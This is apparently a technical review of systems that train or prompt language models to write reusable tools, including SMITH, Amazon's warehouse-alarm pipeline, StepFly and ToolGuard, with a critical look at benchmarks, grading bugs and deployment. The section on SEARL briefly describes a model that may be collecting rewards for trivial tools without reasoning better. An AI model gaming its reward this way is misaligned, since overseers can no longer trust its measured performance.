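| Tool | $r_{\text{eval}}$ | $r_{\text{fmt}}$ | $r_{\text{build}}$ | $r_{\text{judge}}$ |
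|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes two numbers; the evaluator must chain calls and gets 6 of 16 right | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.60 |
| Takes a list of numbers; 16 of 16 right | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Takes a list, but the schema and code use different parameter names, so every call fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The first tool fits all four examples, but the hidden questions show that it isn't general enough. The third shows a weakness in the design, since the judge still rewards a tool that nobody can call.

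According to the paper's appendix, every build task requires the function to be called `solve` and to take a single parameter, `question`, which is hard to reconcile with the argument about schemas. If every task followed this rule, the model had no parameters to design and the tool user only had to pass the question along, so training could teach little about clear interfaces. The judge is even instructed to give such a design low marks. Other examples in the paper use names like `find_lcm`, so it is unclear how strictly the rule applied.

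### Easy examples, hard tests

The 13 training tasks come from Reasoning-Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Tam and colleagues drew the examples in build tasks from the easy levels and the hidden questions from the hardest. For polynomial equations, the examples have degree 1 or 2 and the hidden questions degree 3 to 5. A function that applies the quadratic formula would fit every example but fail on the hidden questions. LATM's checks used more questions of the same kind as its examples, so they could miss this fault.

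The evaluating model starts as a copy of the untrained model, and every five training steps the team replaces it with a copy of the model being trained. Replacing it at every step would make the reward unstable, because the same tool could score differently each time, but if the team never replaced it, it would fall behind as the trained model got better at calling tools.

In an earlier version of the system, the average $r_{\text{eval}}$ halved, from 0.66 to 0.33, in the two steps after the first refresh. The model had started to split its code into several functions, and the schema often named one that didn't exist. Outputs that failed the format check rose from 3% to 29%. Tools that reached the new evaluator scored about the same as before (an average of 5.3 of 8 questions, compared with 5.4), which suggests that the evaluator didn't cause the drop. The judge had favoured well-divided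 code and only halved its score when the named function was missing, so the team changed the judge to give zero in that case.

### Results on new kinds of puzzle

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 60 steps. A training run took 36 to 72 hours on a single graphics card, so repeating SMITH takes less computing than repeating most training research. The team tested the model on the 13 training types and on 10 types left out of training, such as calendar arithmetic, syllogisms and anagrams. For each type, the model wrote a tool from four examples and used it on all the test questions.

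They also reran the older systems with the same 4B model, which makes the systems easier to compare because the original papers used different models. KTCE, a 2025 system, builds its tools in advance, then deletes, rewrites and adds tools over five rounds.

| Method | Seen types (%) | Unseen types (%) | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 58.0 | 55.7 | 3,206 |
| LATM | 77.6 | 58.3 | 174 |
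| LATM with a 30B model | 74.0 | 74.1 | 405 |
| LATM, fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's tools | 81.7 | 65.8 | 207 |
| CRAFT | 74.1 | 76.5 | 418 |
| TroVE | 52.6 | 55.9 | 575 |
| KTCE | 61.0 | 65.1 | 404 |
| ReTool, fine-tuning only | 92.2 | 63.2 | 633 |
| SMITH | 85.2 | 79.9 | 100 |

LATM is the cleanest comparison for SMITH because the two use much the same procedure at test time and differ mainly in training. SMITH scores 21.6 points higher than LATM on the unseen types. It also writes 32 times fewer tokens than the model does when reasoning in text, but LATM achieves most of that saving without training, because a tool call is short.

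The lead over CRAFT is only 3.4 points, and it depends on one group of puzzles:

| | Logic | Games | Algebra | Arithmetic | Algorithms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 27.4 | 89.5 | 94.2 | 76.6 | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| SMITH | 74.2 | 63.7 | 97.9 | 70.6 | 93.0 | 79.9 |

CRAFT scores higher in three of the five groups, and without the logic group it would lead by 88.8% to 81.3%. Its logic score is far below the 49.9% that the same model gets by reasoning in text, so the retrieved functions may have misled the model, or the rerun may still contain a fault. The average weights each group equally, so the single anagram task counts as much as three arithmetic tasks together. SMITH's average had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across repeated evaluations, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The results support the claim that training makes a small model much better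 at writing tools, but they don't show that SMITH is better than CRAFT in general.

ReTool, which scores highest on the seen puzzle types, writes new code for every question and keeps none of it. Tam and colleagues attribute its 29-point drop on unseen types to overfitting. However, *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), which also fine-tunes models on ReTool's data, describes the data as 2,000 maths problems, so the "seen" puzzles were apparently as new to ReTool as the unseen ones. Another possible explanation for the drop is that ReTool received no examples, while SMITH saw four answers in the expected format.

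The rerun also leaves out reinforcement learning, ReTool's main stage. In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning alone brought a 32B model to 40.9% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 67.0%. SMITH has therefore beaten only ReTool's fine-tuning stage, on a much smaller model.

All 23 puzzle types have exact answers that a program can check, and the test questions are already sorted by type. Each tool is therefore reused by design, and the model never has to decide whether to write a new tool for a request. A developer who wants to train a model to write tools for handling customer complaints, for example, would first need a comparable supply of questions with known answers.

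### Other models, tables and images

SMITH's tools also work for models that did not write them. LFM2.5, a model with 350 million parameters, solved 11.6% of the unseen puzzles without tools, 23.4% with tools from the untrained 4B model and 42.9% with SMITH's. With tools from an untrained 30B model, it solved 41.5%. When the 30B model used SMITH's tools instead of its own, its score rose from 71.9% to 74.5% on the unseen types and from 78.1% to 84.6% on the seen ones.

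To test the model on tables, the team made TabMWP harder by mixing each table's relevant rows with hundreds or thousands of others, some with nearly identical names. SMITH scored 40.4%, TroVE 36.4%, CRAFT 30.0% and LATM 19.7%. For images, the team used GQA, where the model had to combine three supplied functions that find objects, answer simple questions about a picture and crop it. SMITH scored 42.6%, compared with 35.0% for LATM and 56.0% for the version of LATM that learned from GPT-4.1. The model wrote ten candidate tools for GQA, and the team kept the one that did best on 100 validation questions, so this result needed more labelled data than the four examples used for puzzles.

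The training also made the models better at using tools that people had supplied. On BFCL, the Berkeley benchmark for function calling, the 4B model's score rose from 45.1% to 48.6% and the score of an 8B version of Qwen3 rose from 43.3% to 55.8%, although neither had trained on BFCL's functions. Learning to write tools and learning to call them therefore don't seem to interfere with each other, at least in small models.

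### Which parts of the training matter

The ablations use the same 4B model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Seen | Unseen | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 47.0 | 19.7 | 20.9 |
| Build tasks only, 30B evaluator | 77.4 | 59.4 | 15.6 | 37.0 |
| Build tasks only, 4B evaluator | 73.9 | 68.8 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| Separate models for building (30B evaluator) and use | 76.4 | 58.9 | 13.9 | 35.0 |
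| SMITH, evaluator never refreshed | 80.3 | 66.9 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| SMITH without the judge | 82.6 | 67.8 | 18.3 | 42.6 |
| SMITH with one hidden question instead of 16 | 78.6 | 73.9 | 46.8 | 32.3 |
| SMITH | 86.6 | 78.3 | 40.4 | 42.6 |

Training with a weaker evaluator led to scores 9.4 points higher on unseen puzzles than training with a strong one. This may be because a 30B model can understand an awkward schema that a 4B model can't, so training with the larger model does less to improve the tool writer.

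Refreshing the evaluator and including the judge each added more than 10 points on the unseen types. The effect of the use tasks is harder to assess. Adding them without refreshing the evaluator gave 66.9%, no better than training on build tasks alone. Tam and colleagues conclude that joint training matters because two separate specialists scored 58.9%, compared with 68.8% for a model trained only to build. But the builder in that pair was trained with the 30B evaluator and scored 59.4% by itself. A fair test would pair the better builder with the tool-calling specialist.

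The untrained model scores 47.0% here and 58.3% as LATM in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Each row reports a single score without an error margin, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

### What the grading bugs changed

TroVE and KTCE first scored 40.6% and 48.7% on the unseen types. After Tam and colleagues fixed faults in how their reruns graded the answers, the scores rose to 55.9% and 65.1%. Each increase is more than four times SMITH's lead over CRAFT. Plain reasoning in text scored 55.7%, so TroVE is level with it and KTCE is ahead. The uncorrected scores would have suggested that both systems' tools did harm.

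In a bitwise arithmetic task, the answer key wrote numbers with the prefix `0x`, as in `0x7975b8c1`, and the grader rejected the same number without it. TroVE's accuracy was 55.0% under this rule and 99.3% when answers were compared by numerical value. With a revised prompt, strict accuracy fell to 27.5% but accuracy by value was still 99.3%, so the drop came from formatting rather than arithmetic.

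Some of KTCE's other faults inflated its score. For several puzzle types, a hand-written solver in its code gave the right answer without calling the model. For about half the types, its generated tool returned an empty string. An average over all types would hide both problems, but reading a handful of the tools would quickly reveal the second.

Grading programs differ elsewhere too. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examined 13 grading programs for MMAD, a benchmark of questions about images. Eleven take the last answer in a model's reply and two take the first. Identical replies score 0.784 or 0.689 depending on which answer is taken.

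Researchers have a stronger incentive to look for faults in their own system than in a rival's, so undetected faults will tend to favour the new method. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model's correct score. The training may still have worked, since better grading might raise the trained model's score too. Grading both models' saved answers with the same program would settle the question. Papers that compare tool-making systems should therefore publish the answers and the tools as well as the average scores.

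### Other systems that train tool creation

The closest earlier work is SAGE, which Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*. Its agent works in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where tasks come in scenarios of three similar requests. Instead of calling the apps directly, the agent usually writes a function and then calls it, and the system stores functions that run without errors. (The paper calls them skills.)

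SAGE trains Qwen2.5-32B on pairs of tasks from the same scenario. If the model completes the second task using a function it wrote during the first, it earns an extra point for the second task, and another for the first if that also succeeded. This rewards actual reuse, which SMITH's build reward only approximates with hidden questions. The model first needed fine-tuning on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because with prompting alone the function library lowered its success rate.

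Wang and colleagues also ran the trained agent with an empty library, the kind of test that showed how little TroVE gained from reuse.

| | Single tasks solved (%) | Scenarios with all three solved (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a library | 69.2 | 51.8 | 3,613 |
| SAGE, empty library | 71.4 | 54.8 | 1,937 |
| SAGE, stored functions | 72.0 | 60.7 | 1,475 |

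Stored functions made almost no difference to success on single tasks but raised success on whole scenarios by 5.9 points, meaning the agent more reliably handled all three versions of a request. Most of the token savings appear even with an empty library and probably come from imitating Claude's shorter runs. The main results rely on labels that identify which scenario a task belongs to. When the system had to find functions by itself, whole-scenario success ranged from 56.0% to 60.1%, depending on the search method.

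The reward in *SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) is easier to earn. A small model gets points for creating a tool in the right format and for any call that runs, as well as for a correct final answer. It scored higher than a model trained with GRPO, a standard method, on three of four sets of questions that combine several facts, and tied on the fourth. It scored lower on two sets of easier maths problems (68.2% against 73.6% on one of them). Rewarding tools before anyone has checked their results creates a predictable risk that the model will collect rewards without reasoning better. Feng and colleagues concede that this may be happening and that many of the tools are trivial.

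Models can also learn to write tools by imitation. Xia and colleagues, who built the Tool-Genesis benchmark, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 successful runs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had written and repaired MCP servers. The model improved at every level of the benchmark when tested on servers that were not in the training data. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to choose, apply and write strategies, which are text rather than callable tools, with task success as the only reward.

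## Turning a written procedure into tested, versioned tools

SMITH learns to write tools from puzzles with known answers. Many companies instead have a written procedure that staff follow every day and records of past cases. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon turned such a procedure into tools that its agent now calls as a fixed set. The agent has used them on more than 5,000 real alarms.

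The alarms come from the outbound dock of a warehouse, where machines and people sort packages and load them for delivery. One blocked conveyor can hold up everything behind it within minutes. The procedure for diagnosing alarms is a decision tree with 44 decision nodes and 19 action nodes. The question at a decision node might be whether a reading has crossed its threshold, what caused the fault, or whether an expensive step is safe. The actions range from sending an alert to shutting down a robot or moving staff.

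An agent was already following the procedure, using a design from *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026). A main agent walks through the tree and hands each node to a sub-agent. The sub-agent writes Python, as in CodeAct, to query the warehouse's data through MCP. An alarm involves three to ten nodes, and the sub-agent made 10 to 20 model calls for each node, mostly to work out the same query again.

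### From a paragraph of text to a function

The new pipeline makes one function for each decision node. Every function takes a warehouse, a time and context, such as the verdicts of earlier nodes. It returns true, false or "no data", along with the measured value, the threshold and an explanation.

One node asks whether a collector belt is empty enough to reduce staffing. For each quadrant of the belt, the procedure calls for a five-minute average up to the latest reading, ignoring readings more than ten minutes old. The pipeline turns such a text into a tool as follows:

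1. The existing sub-agent answers the node's question for three labelled past cases. The trace of its work contains its code, the data it received with all field names and types, and whether each verdict was right.
2. The tool maker, GLM-4.7, reads the procedure's text, the node's place in the tree and the trace, and writes a candidate function.
3. Software runs the candidate on all of the node's labelled training cases, usually between 100 and 200.
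4. If some cases fail, the model first writes a short diagnosis and then rewrites the function. It has three rounds, and the pipeline keeps the version that gets the most cases right.
5. A person decides whether the tool goes into use. If a tool in use raises an error, the sub-agent writes fresh code for that node, as it did before, while the other nodes keep their tools.

In one example of the belt node, step 4 made the function worse. The first candidate was nearly right, but it left out a reading taken exactly at the start of the five-minute window, so it failed six training cases. After two rounds of repair, the function averaged the full ten minutes instead. It failed fewer cases but no longer followed the procedure.

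For example, suppose readings arrive every five minutes, all quadrants have the same reading, and the belt counts as empty enough at 35% or below.

| Last three readings (%) | Procedure | First candidate | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 30 | 40, not empty | 30, empty | 37, not empty |
| 60, 40, 20 | 30, empty | 20, empty | 40, not empty |

The repaired function gets the first case right by accident and the second wrong. If the training cases mostly resemble the first, the pipeline will keep the function.

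### What the trace and the tests contribute

Kujanpää and colleagues count a tool as successful only if it gives the right verdict on all of its node's held-out cases, of which there are again usually 100 to 200. The table shows the percentage of generated tools that succeeded.

| What the tool maker had | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Qwen3 235B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure text only | 75.7 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 56.4 |
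| Text and trace | 84.9 | 83.4 | 71.6 | 60.4 |
| Text and repair | 89.3 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 58.7 |
| Text, trace and repair | 94.5 | 93.6 | 81.1 | 65.8 |

The trace supplies details that the procedure's author took for granted. For example, one tool should return true when there are no violations, but models kept requiring the count to be above zero. When the sub-agent made the same mistake, the trace recorded its verdict as wrong, and the tool maker then left out that requirement.

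Extra repair could not replace the trace for GLM-4.7, which reached only 87.0% without it, even when exploring three repairs per round and using more tokens than the full pipeline. Claude Opus 4.6 needed the trace less. It reached 94.3% with ten rounds of repair alone and 94.5% with the trace, which mainly cut its token use by 29%. A strong model can apparently learn from failed tests much of what it would have learned from a trace.

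The benefit of the diagnosis step also depended on the trace. With three rounds of repair, asking Opus for a diagnosis lowered its success rate from 91.6% to 90.5% when it had no trace, but raised it from 92.8% to 94.5% when it had one.

The figures for the full pipeline come from 30 complete runs, and this is one of the few systems whose developers rebuilt the library many times. With GLM-4.7, each library contained between 39 and 43 fully correct tools out of 44, and 38 nodes got a correct tool in all 30 runs. The design helps keep the libraries consistent because the procedure determines which tools must exist and the pipeline builds each one against its own tests. The order of tasks therefore can't change the library, as it can in systems that learn from a stream of requests.

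### When the procedure is the problem

Four nodes accounted for almost all the remaining failures. Three failed on rare data, such as missing values or a negative number in a denominator, that neither the procedure nor the training cases covered. No training case failed, so the repair loop had nothing to correct. The fourth, the belt node, had an ambiguous description of the averaging window.

The team tested this explanation with Claude Opus 4.6 in runs that never went into production. Adding training cases for the rare data raised the share of fully correct tools from 94.5% to 96.6%, and clarifying the ambiguous text raised it to 99.9%. These results are good evidence about the cause of the failures, but 99.9% is too optimistic a forecast for another procedure, because the team already knew which nodes had failed and why.

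A faulty tool can still be useful. When tools for the worst nodes failed the strict standard, they missed only one to three of about 200 cases. Amazon's library went into use with all 44 of its tools, two of which are not fully correct.

### Fewer errors, shorter delays

Kujanpää and colleagues tested whether the tools improved the agent's diagnoses by running the agent three times on 1,500 historical alarms. Tools reduced the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B as the agent's model, and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air. Both reductions are statistically significant, and each meant roughly 15 fewer errors per 1,500 alarms.

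The versions with and without tools were fine-tuned separately, but this is unlikely to have caused any of the gain. When the team switched off the tools for the Qwen agent trained with them, its error rate rose to 3.1%, about the same as for the agent that never had any.

The tools prevented two common mistakes found in the agent's records. The sub-agent sometimes used a similar but wrong measurement, and sometimes reached the right verdict but reported it incorrectly to the main agent. The team attributes the improvement to less variation between runs. That is plausible, but they report average accuracy rather than the share of alarms the agent got right in all three runs, which would measure reliability more directly.

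The tools also made the agent faster. The table gives production times relative to the original system, since Amazon keeps the actual times secret.

| Model | Who does the work at each node | Median time | Time within which 99% of alarms finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Sub-agent writes code | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 32B | Sub-agent calls a tool | 58 | 59 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Main agent calls a tool | 26 | 29 |

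The first two rows differ only in the tools, so the tools cut the median time by 42%. Between the second and third rows, Amazon changed the agent's model and also let the main agent call the tools directly instead of through a sub-agent, which was possible because a tool returns only a short verdict. In an offline test with GLM-4.5-Air in both designs, direct calls cut the median time by 62%. That is more than the 55% drop between the second and third rows, so the new model probably didn't speed up the agent and may have slowed it slightly.

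### How soon the tools pay for themselves

Generating the whole library took about 800,000 tokens. With tools, the Qwen agent wrote an average of 6,225 tokens per alarm instead of 14,998, a saving of 8,773. By the break-even rule for created tools, the library pays for itself after

$$\frac{800{,}000}{14{,}998 - 6{,}225} \approx 91 \text{ alarms.}$$

This estimate assumes every token costs the same, but the tool maker is a much larger model than the agent. If its tokens cost ten times as much, the figure rises to about 910 alarms, still far below the 5,000 already handled. The estimate also leaves out the input tokens the agent saves, which would lower the figure, and people's work on labels and reviews, which would raise it. That work probably costs more than all the tokens, but the paper does not report its cost.

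Replacing a tool uses about 18,000 tokens on average, roughly as many as the library saves on two alarms. Upkeep therefore needs little computation and mainly takes up the reviewer's time.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a system that generates workflow code in advance. On 400 function-calling tasks from the Berkeley benchmark, the system broke even after about 17 requests. Amazon's numbers are the better guide to practice, because this figure comes from a benchmark and most of the team works for a company in this business.

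### Three faults that the tools exposed

Amazon runs the update procedure $U$ offline. The library $T_k$ does not change while the agent works, and a new version replaces it only after passing the held-out cases and a manual review. The agent does not depend on any particular version of a tool, so Amazon can install a new version by changing a setting, without retraining the model. It can restore an old version the same way, but has not yet had to.

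Every call leaves a record of the tool's version, its inputs and its output. A monitoring agent reads these records in batches and looks for changes that no single alarm would reveal. The records and the tools' error messages exposed three faults in the systems that supply the data:

- One field had a different type in the production system than in the offline one. Freshly generated code had silently adapted to the difference. The tool raised the same error every time, which led the team to the cause.
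- One data source reported all events so far, while the procedure referred only to events still active. The tool had passed its offline tests, but in production it returned "true" suspiciously often.
- One data source switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. The monitoring agent noticed that the values had shifted.

The first fault shows a drawback and a benefit of freezing a tool. A frozen tool fails when a field changes, but the failure is visible. Code written afresh for each alarm can handle the change, but then nobody learns that the data has changed. Falling back to fresh code when the frozen tool fails lets the agent finish handling the alarm while the error stays in the log.

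The fallback starts only when a tool is missing or raises an error, so it doesn't protect against the other two faults. A tool that compares 0.75 with a threshold of 70 raises no error and returns the wrong verdict on every alarm until someone notices. Kujanpää and colleagues don't report how many such faults the monitoring agent missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

Freezing a tool makes its behaviour repeatable, but the version number alone isn't enough to reproduce an old verdict. The tools read live data and get each site's thresholds from a separate store, so the same version can return a different verdict after either changes. An exact replay needs the raw data as well as the logged inputs. The behaviour of the agent that uses the tools is even harder to repeat. *Chronicle* (2026) partly solves this by recording an agent's run and replaying it, with new code running only at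 chosen points. Full replays of six recorded failures gave the same result in all 20 repetitions.

### Who checks the checkers

Experts specified the logic for each node, and programmers turned it into a program that labelled all the training and held-out cases. The tests therefore measure agreement with that program, including any mistakes in it.

Amazon's tools have to handle live data that may have gaps, while the labelling program reads complete historical records in a different format. But the experts' logic was already in code, and a programmer could have adapted it by hand. Kujanpää and colleagues expect the pipeline to be better than hand-written tools mostly for maintenance, since it can regenerate a tool whenever the data changes. They did not test this, as the study compares created tools with fresh code but not with tools written by people.

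The pipeline may need few labels. With five labelled cases per node, 91.8% of tools were fully correct. A version without labels generated ten candidates per node and used their majority verdict in place of the labelled answer, reaching 91.6%. It relied on stronger models to judge and diagnose the candidates, and it scored 8.6 points lower with only one candidate. People would still have to approve the results, because the team can't guarantee that the automatic checks catch every failure, and only the procedure's author can decide what an ambiguous sentence was meant to say.

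Approval also has to cover what a tool does, which a version number doesn't show. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of development practices, notes that an integrity check shows which package someone distributed but doesn't replace a review of its behaviour. It also describes a staged release that starts with replays and a sandbox, then moves through a small trial and an independent review to general use.

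*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) gives thresholds for a similar process, in which fixed code gradually takes over from an agent in handling technical incidents. A workflow can drop its last model call only after at least 50 successful runs and 99% consistency in the model's classifications. It must also pass all regression tests without the model, and a person must review the logic. Fifty successful runs are a modest requirement, since the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. A model can also be consistently wrong, so the tests and the review matter more than the consistency score.

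Amazon's tool-making system has so far run in one application, at a dock with a detailed procedure and plenty of data. Two other projects that turn documents into code give some evidence of how widely the approach applies.

### Microsoft's troubleshooting guides

*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, now in use, that follows Microsoft's guides for diagnosing faults in online services. The guides contain database queries, averaging 27 lines, with blanks for details such as the time of the incident. An agent that rewrites these queries each time tends to drop a condition or make a syntax error. To avoid this, a model turns each query into a small tool beforehand. The tool takes the details as parameters and returns the finished query. Out of 258 attempts, 251 produced a correct tool, and all seven failures came from mishandled escape characters.

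The table shows the percentage of 80 past incidents that the agent diagnosed correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Without query tools | With query tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73.8 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 92.5 |
| Grok-3 | 85.6 | 88.8 |

GPT-4.1's gain of only two incidents may be due to chance, but the gains of more than ten points for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini are less likely to be. These tools do less than Amazon's because they only fill in a query and leave the interpretation to the agent.

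A prototype now runs hundreds of times a week for more than 70 teams, and the median time to resolve an incident has fallen by about 34%. That figure reflects the whole system, including its planning and parallel work, not the tools alone. The written guides were again the bottleneck. Mao and colleagues found that most of the 92 guides they studied were unsuitable for automation as written, and experienced engineers revised the test guides first. The agent mainly reads data, and engineers review its conclusions before acting on them.

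### An outside test of compiled rules

The second project, ToolGuard, is the only one of the three that an outside team has tested. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) present it in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. ToolGuard turns a company's rules into Python functions, called guards, that check a tool call before it runs. A guard can block the cancellation of a ticket that doesn't qualify. A model assigns each rule to the tools it affects, writes examples that obey or break the rule, and turns them into tests. It then revises the guard until the guard passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts. People can review the assignments and the code. Langflow, a program for building agents, includes ToolGuard as a beta feature with separate modes for generating and reusing guards, according to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*.

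The best guards passed an average of 82% of 61 human-written tests when a person had assigned the rules, and 75% when a model had. Zwerdling and colleagues then ran an agent on the 22 τ-bench airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the rules forbid. The share of tasks it got right in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% without the guards to 50.0% with them.

In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks of the newer τ²-bench, including those where the agent should do what the customer asks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right in all four attempts, without and with the guards.

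| Agent | All tasks | Agent should refuse | Agent should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 → 52 | 75.0 → 87.5 | 19.2 → 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 58 | 95.8 → 100 | 50.0 → 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 → 44 | 75.0 → 79.2 | 23.1 → 11.5 |

The guards improved refusals for every agent, in line with the original result. But they also blocked legitimate requests, which a test of only forbidden requests could not detect. Sonnet, the best agent without guards, lost the most, dropping 14 points overall, or seven tasks. The other two agents' results changed by only two or three tasks each.

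Kang and colleagues say the guards blocked these requests because, in this test, they did not receive the conversation with the customer. Many of the airline's rules depend on what was said in it, such as whether the customer has confirmed a booking. Zwerdling and colleagues include the conversation among a guard's inputs, so the test may have used a weaker version of their design. Kang and colleagues also promote a rival method, in which a model reads the conversation and checks each action against the rules. This method raised all three agents' scores by 6 to 12 points. When they hid the conversation from a simpler version of this checker, the agent failed all 104 attempts at legitimate requests.

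Fixed code works well for checking a date or a fare class, but it has trouble judging whether "go ahead then" counts as consent. Trooskens and colleagues found a similar limit with scanned invoices. Code that relied on text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. When the fixed code called a model to read each field, it reached 80.0%, the same as a model working alone. The steps and schema of such a tool stay fixed, but its output can again vary between runs because it calls a model.
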